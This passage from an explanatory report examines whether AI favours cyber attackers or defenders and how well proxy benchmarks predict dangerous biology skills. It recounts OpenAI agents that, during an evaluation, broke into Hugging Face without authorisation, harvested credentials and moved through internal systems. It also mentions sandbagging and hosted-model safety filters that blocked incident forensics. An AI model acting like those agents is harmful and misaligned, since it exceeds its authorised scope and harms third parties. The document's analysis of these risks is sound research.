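Defenders also have to complete a chain of steps: find a flaw, triage it, write a patch, test and release it, and get it installed. Suppose they succeed at each of the first four steps 95% of the time, but only 20% of machines have the patch when attackers start using the flaw. Then the patch protects about 16% of machines. A model that wrote perfect patches would raise this only to 17%, while getting 80% of machines updated in time would raise it to 65%.

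A 16% success rate may be good enough for an attacker with many targets, but a defender who protects 16% of machines leaves the other 84% exposed. Retries also help defenders less at the last step, when the patch has to be installed. A developer can rewrite a patch that fails its tests, but installing it after a break-in doesn't recover the stolen data.

On the other hand, the attacker in the earlier example had to complete five steps, so defenders could stop most attempts by making any one step difficult. Separating the parts of a network might do this even if the original flaw stayed unpatched. The need to complete every step weakens the common argument that attackers need to succeed only once while defenders have to stop everything. Guo, Potter and colleagues make that argument but accept that layered defences reduce the attackers' advantage. They think putting those defences fully in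 place will take time.

The chain calculation leaves out how long each step takes. Published figures for delays cover different stages and kinds of flaw, so adding them would not give a meaningful total:

| Stage | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor fixes a flaw reported by the Zero Day Initiative | Typically about 110 days; 28% within 90 days | Mosk, for Glasswing companies before they had Mythos |
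| A vendor patches a flaw after someone detects an attack using it | Median of 9 days, mean of 34 | Jibunoh and colleagues, cited by Mosk |
| Linux distributions ship a fix after a flaw becomes public | Median of 1 day; 79% within 30 days | Mosk, for the same companies' flaws before access |
| Hospitals deploy a fix | Average of 471 days | Guo, Potter and colleagues, citing another source |

(The Zero Day Initiative is a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to vendors. It publishes a flaw once the vendor has shipped a fix, so the slowest repairs may be missing from the first row.)

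The hospital figure is a mean, so a few very old systems could raise it a lot. The gap between the median and the mean in the second row shows how large this effect can be. Even so, the table suggests that installing a patch can take much longer than writing it, and a better patch-writing model wouldn't shorten that delay.

Faster exploits make the most difference to defenders who already patch quickly. Suppose AI cuts the time attackers need to build an exploit after a patch comes out from 30 days to three. A company that installs every patch within 14 days used to be safe but is now exposed for up to 11 days. A hospital that takes 471 days was already exposed for 441 days, and that rises to 468.

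### Predictions about who gains

Guo, Potter and colleagues conclude that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Besides slow deployment and the different consequences of failure for each side, they cite attackers' ability to reuse many defensive tools. A tool that finds flaws for developers can also find them for intruders, and one that explains why a program crashed can help someone build an exploit. They add that attackers value scale, which automation provides, while defenders need reliability, which current models often lack.

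The paper also says attackers and defenders may find different flaws in the same software, because models' answers vary by chance. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, of which defenders find 60 and attackers find 10. If both sets are random, defenders will have found about six of the attackers' ten, leaving about four that attackers can use. If both sides find the easiest flaws first, defenders will have found all ten. Who benefits from a better search therefore depends on how much the two sides' discoveries overlap, which the paper doesn't measure.

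Guo, Potter and colleagues think the balance may shift towards defenders in the longer term. Models could help write patches and check them automatically, and help prove mathematically that important programs lack certain kinds of flaw. As defenders removed more flaws, attackers would need more resources to find the rest. This argument is stronger for old, stable software than for programs that keep changing, since new code brings new flaws.

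The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) reaches a similar judgement. It predicts that AI will help attackers in the near term because it can speed up studying targets, finding flaws and deceiving people. Checking alerts, coordinating a response and deploying patches are harder to speed up because they involve several teams and a mistake can disrupt important systems. Defenders could gain in the long run, but only with sustained investment and coordination. The report predicts that limiting access to powerful models will delay the problem but not solve it. It also notes that no widely accepted method exists for measuring AI's cybersecurity abilities, so its forecast relies more on expert judgement than on data.

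Anthropic also expects defenders to gain in the long run, though attackers might gain first. To give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, it offered up to $100 million of free use of the model and pledged $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, according to Mosk. Anthropic sells these models, so it benefits if people believe that better models will eventually make software safer. But the two groups above, which don't sell them, have similar expectations.

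The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warns that without intervention AI could give attackers a "decisive and dangerous advantage", but it presents this as a risk that the US government can reduce (CNAS, 2025). *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examines separate aspects of cyber operations and how different levels of AI progress might strengthen or weaken the case for each side. This approach suits jagged models better than a single verdict, because a model may improve some parts of an operation much more than others.

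The main forecasts predict the same order of events, but their timing ("short term", "near term") is too vague for one year's data to refute. The most important practical disagreement is whether defenders will find a way to deploy fixes faster, or whether better models will just add to the backlog of known but unpatched flaws.

### What the 2026 data show

Mosk compared 13 Glasswing companies with 267 Chinese companies from October 2025 to September 2026. After the launch, the companies with access disclosed about 120% more flaws than they would have if they had followed the Chinese companies' trend, or about 36 more per company each month. The two groups differ in size and disclosure rules, so Mosk also compared the Glasswing companies with 26 large companies outside China. This showed an increase of only about 40%, but it covered a shorter period that ended in May, before the largest rises.

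Vendors didn't become slower at fixing flaws reported by outsiders. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%, but they cover only flaws that vendors had fixed and made public. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month and had not yet disclosed most of them. The 13 companies publicly disclosed about 470 more flaws a month than before. At that additional rate, disclosing 10,000 would take about 21 months. This comparison is rough because the two figures cover different groups of organisations and flaws, but it suggests that repair could become a bottleneck even though published fix times look good.

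Mosk also measured how soon attackers used newly disclosed flaws, based on one US government catalogue and one from the security company VulnCheck. These are the figures for flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, before the official launch:

| Companies whose software had the flaws | Exploited by October 2026 | Share of exploited flaws that attackers were using by publication | Median time from publication to first evidence of exploitation |
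|---|---|---|---|
| 13 Glasswing companies | 2.4% | 57% | 0 days |
| 26 large companies outside China | 1.4% | 44% | 6 days |
| Chinese companies | 1.6% | 25% | 175 days |
| All others | 1.5% | 41% | 17 days |

Most disclosed flaws never appeared in either catalogue, so a count of flaws is a poor measure of danger. When attackers used a flaw in a Glasswing company's software, they had usually started before the flaw was public. Finding the flaw earlier might have prevented those first attacks, but installing patches faster would not have. The dates show when someone reported an attack, which may be long after it began. Slower detection probably explains much of the delay for Chinese products, many of which are routers and cameras.

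After the launch, the share of Glasswing companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese companies. The number of attacks may have fallen less, because finding more flaws that nobody exploits also lowers the share. If attackers exploit two of 100 disclosed flaws, the share is 2%. If a model finds another 100 that nobody exploits, the share falls to 1%, but the number of exploited flaws is still two.

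That is close to what happened. The companies continued to disclose about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The number of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before they become public, didn't change significantly either. According to Mosk's abstract, AI helped defenders fix more flaws before attackers exploited them. But according to the more cautious detailed analysis, the additional flaws were mostly ones attackers weren't using, and there is not yet evidence that finding them prevented attacks. The numbers are too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction, and attackers had probably prepared many of the zero-days before April.

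However, the number of Glasswing companies' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds relative to the large companies outside China, roughly in line with disclosures. Attacks did not rise with it, which suggests that building exploits was not the main limit on attackers during those months, at least for this software. If so, a model's score at building exploits could improve a lot without a similar increase in attacks.

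The data can't show whether AI shortened the time between disclosure and exploitation. Only five of the Glasswing companies' flaws from the launch period were first exploited in the 90 days after disclosure, so a change in the median time could easily be due to chance.

### Tracing claims about AI-assisted attacks

Evidence about how often attackers use AI is weaker than evidence about flaws, partly because victims rarely know what software an attacker used. In their 2025 review, Guo, Potter and colleagues found that most AI-driven attacks on software had taken place in research settings, while attacks that deceived people were already common. In one Hong Kong case where the role of AI is clear, criminals used deepfakes to impersonate a chief financial officer on a video call and stole $25 million.

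The review's percentages are harder to interpret. It cites a 135% increase in social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker) after ChatGPT became popular, and a 260% increase in voice phishing from 2022 to 2023. Both figures compare one period with an earlier one, so they don't show how many of the attacks used AI or how many would have happened anyway.

The review also quotes CrowdStrike, which sells security software, as reporting a 75% annual increase in intrusions "with AI enhancement". The review then gives the example of a criminal group that took passwords from a cloud service and used ChatGPT while managing the victim's cloud resources. The group did use AI, but the example doesn't show that it needed ChatGPT to break in. Unit 42's malware collection is also a reason for caution, since few of its AI-related samples had reached computers that the company protected.

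### The Hugging Face investigation

Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the attack began when a malicious dataset made a processing computer run the attacker's code. The agents then collected passwords and other credentials and moved into several internal systems. A language model that sorts the company's security alerts helped detect the attack.

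Hugging Face staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried leading models through commercial services, but the safety filters blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own computers. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

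Reports that Hugging Face used a self-hosted open-weight model are therefore accurate. The company did so because the hosted models' safeguards blocked the work. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data and the exposed credentials inside the company, which the disclosure describes as a second benefit. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical account published 11 days after the disclosure, also says the company used GLM-5.2.

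Both accounts come from Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and so benefits when people use them. The disclosure doesn't name the models whose safeguards got in the way, so it is hard to judge whether special access would have helped. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest security models through separate programmes. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack.

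GLM-5.2 was much weaker than Mythos at building exploits, scoring 21.4 on ExploitBench compared with 57.2 in US government tests that Mosk cites. But staff needed to sort thousands of recorded commands, which is a different task from taking control of a browser, and a stronger model would have been no use to them if it refused to read the log.

Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the attack when it published its disclosure. OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged that the agents were running on its own models during an evaluation. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) describes the model as having acted on its own. The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can complete a long chain of steps against a real company. We can't infer much from it about how often criminals can do the same, because they may lack similar models or the computing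 power to run so many agents.

### What can be predicted

A useful forecast starts with a specific attacker or defender and a specific task. For example, a software company could give a model an old version of its code, count the real flaws the model finds, and record how long staff take to triage and fix them. With data on how quickly customers install updates, the company could then reasonably estimate how many machines the model could help protect within a month. A tester could similarly measure how often a model turns a published patch into a working exploit within a fixed budget, with and without an expert's help.

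The same model could favour defenders in one setting and attackers in another. Firefox normally updates itself, so the fixes that its developers credited to Mythos could reach many users quickly. A hospital with equipment that it can't easily update might benefit little from the model's discoveries, while an attacker could use the published patches to work out how to break in.

The forecasts also go out of date quickly, because access to models changes. Mosk cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that two leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well on security tasks as US models from four to seven months earlier. If a model like Mythos became freely available after a similar delay, many attackers would have it before a hospital that takes 471 days to install patches had installed those from the first month of Glasswing.

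No one can yet combine such forecasts to determine which side will gain across all software, because the numbers of undiscovered flaws and undetected attacks are unknown and people change their behaviour in response to the model. Mosk estimates that after the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Part of the decline may continue an earlier trend, but if the rest is real, Mythos also affected the security of companies that never had access to it. Attackers could similarly move to easier targets, so attacks on the protected companies could fall without a fall in the total.

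## What can a safety test of one ability say about another?

Testers can't let someone make a biological weapon to see whether a model would help, so they measure something safer and assume that the score reflects the dangerous ability. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes one widely used test, the Virology Capabilities Test from the non-profit SecureBio, as 322 troubleshooting questions about laboratory work. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a language model called Beam. A high score is therefore direct evidence that a model knows about laboratory methods, but only indirect evidence that it could help someone produce a dangerous virus.

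A substitute test like this works only if the ability it measures predicts the other one. In people it often does, since a virologist who can explain why a cell culture died has probably had cultures die in their own lab work. A language model learned its explanation from text, so it might explain the failure equally well but be unable to guide a beginner through the procedure.

The test can then mislead in either direction. If a model scores high but gives little practical help, its developer may restrict it unnecessarily and block biologists' legitimate questions. If it scores low but is strong in a related dangerous ability, the developer may release it without the safeguards it needs.

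Both errors can be common even when the two abilities are fairly well correlated. Suppose that, across models, test scores and dangerous ability follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.675, the average that Ren and colleagues found between ordinary benchmarks. Flagging the top-scoring tenth of models would catch only about 45% of the most dangerous tenth. Catching 90% of them would require flagging about 43% of all models. Developers rarely know the real correlation, because calculating it requires measuring the dangerous ability.

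Low scores can mislead after developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Developers may check whether the knowledge is gone with WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that a lower score doesn't show that the ability has been completely or robustly removed. In cybersecurity, ExploitBench showed that testing only whether models can trigger security flaws would have hidden most of Claude Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 in exploiting them.

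### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence that high scores can mislead comes from biology. In 2025, a leading model scored 43.8% on virology troubleshooting questions, while experts scored 22.1%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory.

The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks from June to August 2025. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using language models before the researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that normally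 block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

The researchers modelled the tasks on the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. After a pipetting exercise, participants had to keep human cells alive through several rounds of growth, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. A final task was to measure RNA. Participants were given goals but no instructions, and an inventory that included irrelevant materials. They could try each task as often as they liked, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

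The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks: growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

The model group showed some signs of a benefit. In that group, 68.8% completed the cell task, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days earlier. The researchers also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

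Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 30% of beginners could complete a task with the internet alone, the central estimate would be 43% with a language model, with an interval from 22% to 79%. The trial is therefore compatible with language models somewhat lowering beginners' success rate, modestly raising it, or more than doubling it.

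The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core sequence. At the internet group's actual success rate, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair for the average task, but for the core sequence alone, the simple comparison is consistent with models having cut completion to about 1.6% or raised it to about 17%.

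The result also comes from mid-2025 models, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate of what leading models could do. The trial was easier than real life in one way, though, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain the materials themselves.

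### Written tests from the same period

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners written biology questions and let them use many of the same models. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with models and working with the internet alone. Their results on two virology tests look very different from those in the laboratory:

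| | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 5.1% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 10.4% | 4.0 |
| Laboratory: growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Laboratory: all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

On both written tests, the beginners with models also beat experts who had the internet but no AI (22.2% and 31.0%). Zhang and colleagues report that, across the whole study, models made beginners 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high.

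Ten people are a small sample, and they weren't the people who worked in the laboratory. The internet may also have been a better alternative to language models in the laboratory, where both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. A video can show a beginner what healthy cells look like, but it's harder to search for the answer to an obscure troubleshooting question.

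Another result from Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation. When they gave participants the key scientific paper for a virology design task, people with models scored 53.4% and people without them scored 58.2%, which was not a meaningful difference. The researchers suspect the paper removed the need to search for information, the step where the models had helped most. This result is less reliable than the others because the instructions had an omission and the models sometimes refused to help.

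Even on written questions, which involve no lab work, a model's own score overstated what its users achieved. On a molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, while beginners with access to models scored 25.3%.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

Many people attributed the laboratory result to tacit knowledge, practical skill that is learned by doing and hard to get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and the think tank RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they found that tacit knowledge was only part of the explanation.

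They focused on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right fragments from a collection and then assemble them. Choosing the fragments is purely analytical, so a language model should be able to help. In the model group, 60 people requested materials, and the original study counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to assemble the DNA correctly, so poor laboratory technique looked like the main obstacle.

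But many of those 56 had requested several fragments, and only some of these were correct. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong fragments and another four used the wrong assembly method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work.

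In the conversations, the models often gave wrong advice, so gaps in their own knowledge explain part of the difference between the written test and laboratory results. They could answer hard troubleshooting questions better than experts but struggled to tell a beginner which pieces of DNA to use. A single biology score would hide this difference between related tasks.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. SecureBio has some interest in this conclusion because it created the virology test whose relevance the trial put in doubt, but the notebook evidence doesn't depend on that interest. Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 that scores on the virology test had risen to between 55% and 61% for the latest models. The laboratory results come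 from only one period, so only another trial could show how much extra practical help these improvements provide.

The trial's result surprised experts and skilled forecasters, who had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks. But the trial measured only lab skill, which is one part of the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters also considered a future trial in which models made beginners five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Few people want to cause an outbreak, and doing so takes more than the skills in the trial.

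### Separate limits for separate dangers

When models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, companies could use those scores to help rule out serious risk, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, so the scores can no longer help rule it out. The trial shows that high scores don't establish that a model is dangerous either.

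In METR's essay, one of the trial's researchers proposes running laboratory trials about every six months to check what the benchmarks mean. The main obstacle is time rather than cost. The trial took four people more than a year, and companies released four leading models while it was running. It cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions.

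Another option is to build better substitute tests. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 tasks that use raw data from routine experiments. Its designers wanted to include the ambiguous images and conflicting observations that tests based on published figures may miss. Interpreting such data is closer to laboratory work than answering exam questions is, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a person could carry out the experiment.

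Companies also avoid relying on one overall score. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks three areas separately, including biological and chemical abilities and cybersecurity, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its Astra model, a decision that a virology score would not have helped it make.

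Morris and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google also use their frameworks to look for high ability in particular dangerous areas. Anthropic ran its own trials of whether Claude helped beginners plan how to acquire biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues report that the beginners benefited notably from Claude's help, and that this finding contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

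Separate thresholds reduce but don't eliminate the need to infer one danger from another. Within biology, a company still has to judge from a written test how much practical help a model could give. OpenAI's framework also relies on an inference from one area to another. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. A model with modest hacking skills could be misaligned in other harmful ways, so a low cyber score is weak evidence that those safeguards are unnecessary.

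The previous section's estimate that open-weight models lag four to seven months behind the leaders comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Both figures come from cyber tests alone, so they don't measure the lag in biology, persuasion or any other ability.

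A government that wanted to estimate the lag in biology would have to measure it separately. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a little below the latest models in the newspaper's figures. To convert that difference into months, the government would need to know when a closed model first reached 52% under the same conditions. Even then, it would know only the lag in answering virology questions, which might differ from the lag in helping someone with laboratory work.

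### Can the shape of a profile warn of danger?

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that a model's whole capability profile could reveal risks that separate thresholds miss. They support this with reasoning rather than experiments, and call for research on how jaggedness relates to real-world harm.

One argument is that when a model's weakest skills improve, it may be getting closer to being able to carry out a whole cyberattack or biological attack, because these require reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together. Morris and colleagues also expect improvement in the weakest skills to make new dangerous strengths more likely.

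Some evidence fits this idea. Models' benchmark scores tend to rise together, and Anthropic attributes Mythos's security skills to general improvements. But the minimum depends on which skills a tester includes. Claude Opus 4.6 was reportedly very bad at reading clocks, yet it wrote working malware for Hortea and colleagues, so a minimum that included clock reading would have been falsely reassuring. The idea would be more useful if testers included only the skills that a particular attack requires, but nobody has shown that this would predict new dangers.

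The minimum and the jaggedness index can also give conflicting signals. Morris and colleagues propose watching the index because large changes in it may mean that skills are moving apart. In their Gemini example, the weaker score rose sharply, which would be a warning under the argument for watching the minimum, but the index fell because the two scores had moved closer together.

They argue that a model with exceptional technical skill but poor judgement might cause accidents by pursuing a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences, which they call the "Golem Problem". The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation may be an example, since they were highly skilled and did something their developer had not authorised. But the break-in alone doesn't show that poor judgement was the cause, because a model might foresee harm and go ahead anyway. To test the argument,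 researchers could compare accident rates among models with similar technical skill but different judgement scores.

Better judgement would not necessarily prevent deliberate misuse. In *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, Chawla, Singh and colleagues distinguish harm caused by a model's incompetence from harm caused by people who exploit the model. They expect harm from incompetence to decline as models improve, while harm from exploitation may persist or grow.

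Researchers had six models rate the expected benefit and risk of 609 tasks from 27 computer occupations on a scale from 0 to 5, and human experts checked some of the ratings. Average benefit ranged from 2.70 to 4.13 across occupations, while average risk ranged from 1.50 to 4.16. Health informatics specialists and document managers had almost the same expected benefit (3.71 and 3.74) but quite different risks (3.58 and 2.69). These ratings are model estimates from one point in time, so they don't show how much harm occurred or whether it changes as models improve.

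Jaggedness might also make a model safer. Morris and colleagues argue that a very uneven system may depend on people for what it can't do, which would arguably make it less likely to escape human control than a system with more even abilities. The calculation for a five-step attack in the previous section supports part of this, because one weak step greatly reduced the chance of success without help. Similarly, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on research projects could do all the engineering but didn't produce results that the original authors accepted.

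Whether a model's need for human help makes it safe depends on who is helping. A criminal who can do the missing step will do it willingly. Well-meaning people may also fail to notice a model's mistakes, as the Boston Consulting Group consultants did on the brand strategy case. Nobody has yet tested whether uneven models are easier to control than smoother ones with the same average ability.

### When a missing ability supports a safety claim

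A model's inability to do something supports a developer's argument that it is safe only if the harm requires that ability. A model's failure to read clocks wouldn't stop an attack on a network, and its failure to build a difficult exploit might not either, if the attacker has a stolen password.

Testers also have to show that the model really lacks the ability. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score for building exploits more than doubled when Kang and colleagues used a harness that kept the model working. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging as an area for further research, not as one of the abilities it formally tracks.

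A model that repeatedly fails a task may still be able to do it. If a model fails 100 independent attempts, a tester can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 3%. A model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 100 attempts 37% of the time, but an attacker who made 300 attempts with it would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If a single success is enough to cause harm, a developer would need to test far more than 100 attempts or have a good reason to think that an attacker can't make many.

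Tools and human help can also fill gaps in a model's abilities. Hong and colleagues gave participants several models and the internet, which is more realistic than testing one model alone. Even so, METR notes that the trial may underestimate real-world ability, because users take time to learn what models can do and outside developers may need months to build useful tools around them. For example, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture of their work. But people who used the models more heavily or uploaded more pictures weren't significantly more successful at growing cells.

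If beginners fail at a task with a model's help, that is poor evidence about what the model could do for an expert. Hong and colleagues point out that a trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a beginner may follow bad advice for days. A developer who claims that a model wouldn't help a skilled attacker therefore needs a trial in which experts work with and without it.

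Such a comparison could be useful even if the model has some dangerous ability. If skilled people with good tools did no better with the model than without it, the developer would have evidence that releasing it adds little danger. But the trial would have to be large enough to rule out a worrying benefit. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, as the wide interval in the beginners' trial shows.

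Comparing a new model with existing ones is an easier way to apply the same idea. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that a Meta coding model scored at or below other open models on two virology tests. It also scored about as well as human experts, so the results couldn't support a claim that it lacked virology knowledge, only that it offered little that wasn't already available. The scores also don't show whether it helped people more in the laboratory, because two models with the same written score may differ in how well they guide a beginner.

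A safety claim also has to hold for as long as the model is in use. If a company hosts a model and a later trial finds a danger, the company can tighten the safeguards, as METR points out. But it can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The developer of such a model is assuming that nobody will ever find the right prompt, add the missing tool or supply the missing skill, a much stronger assumption than any test before release can justify.
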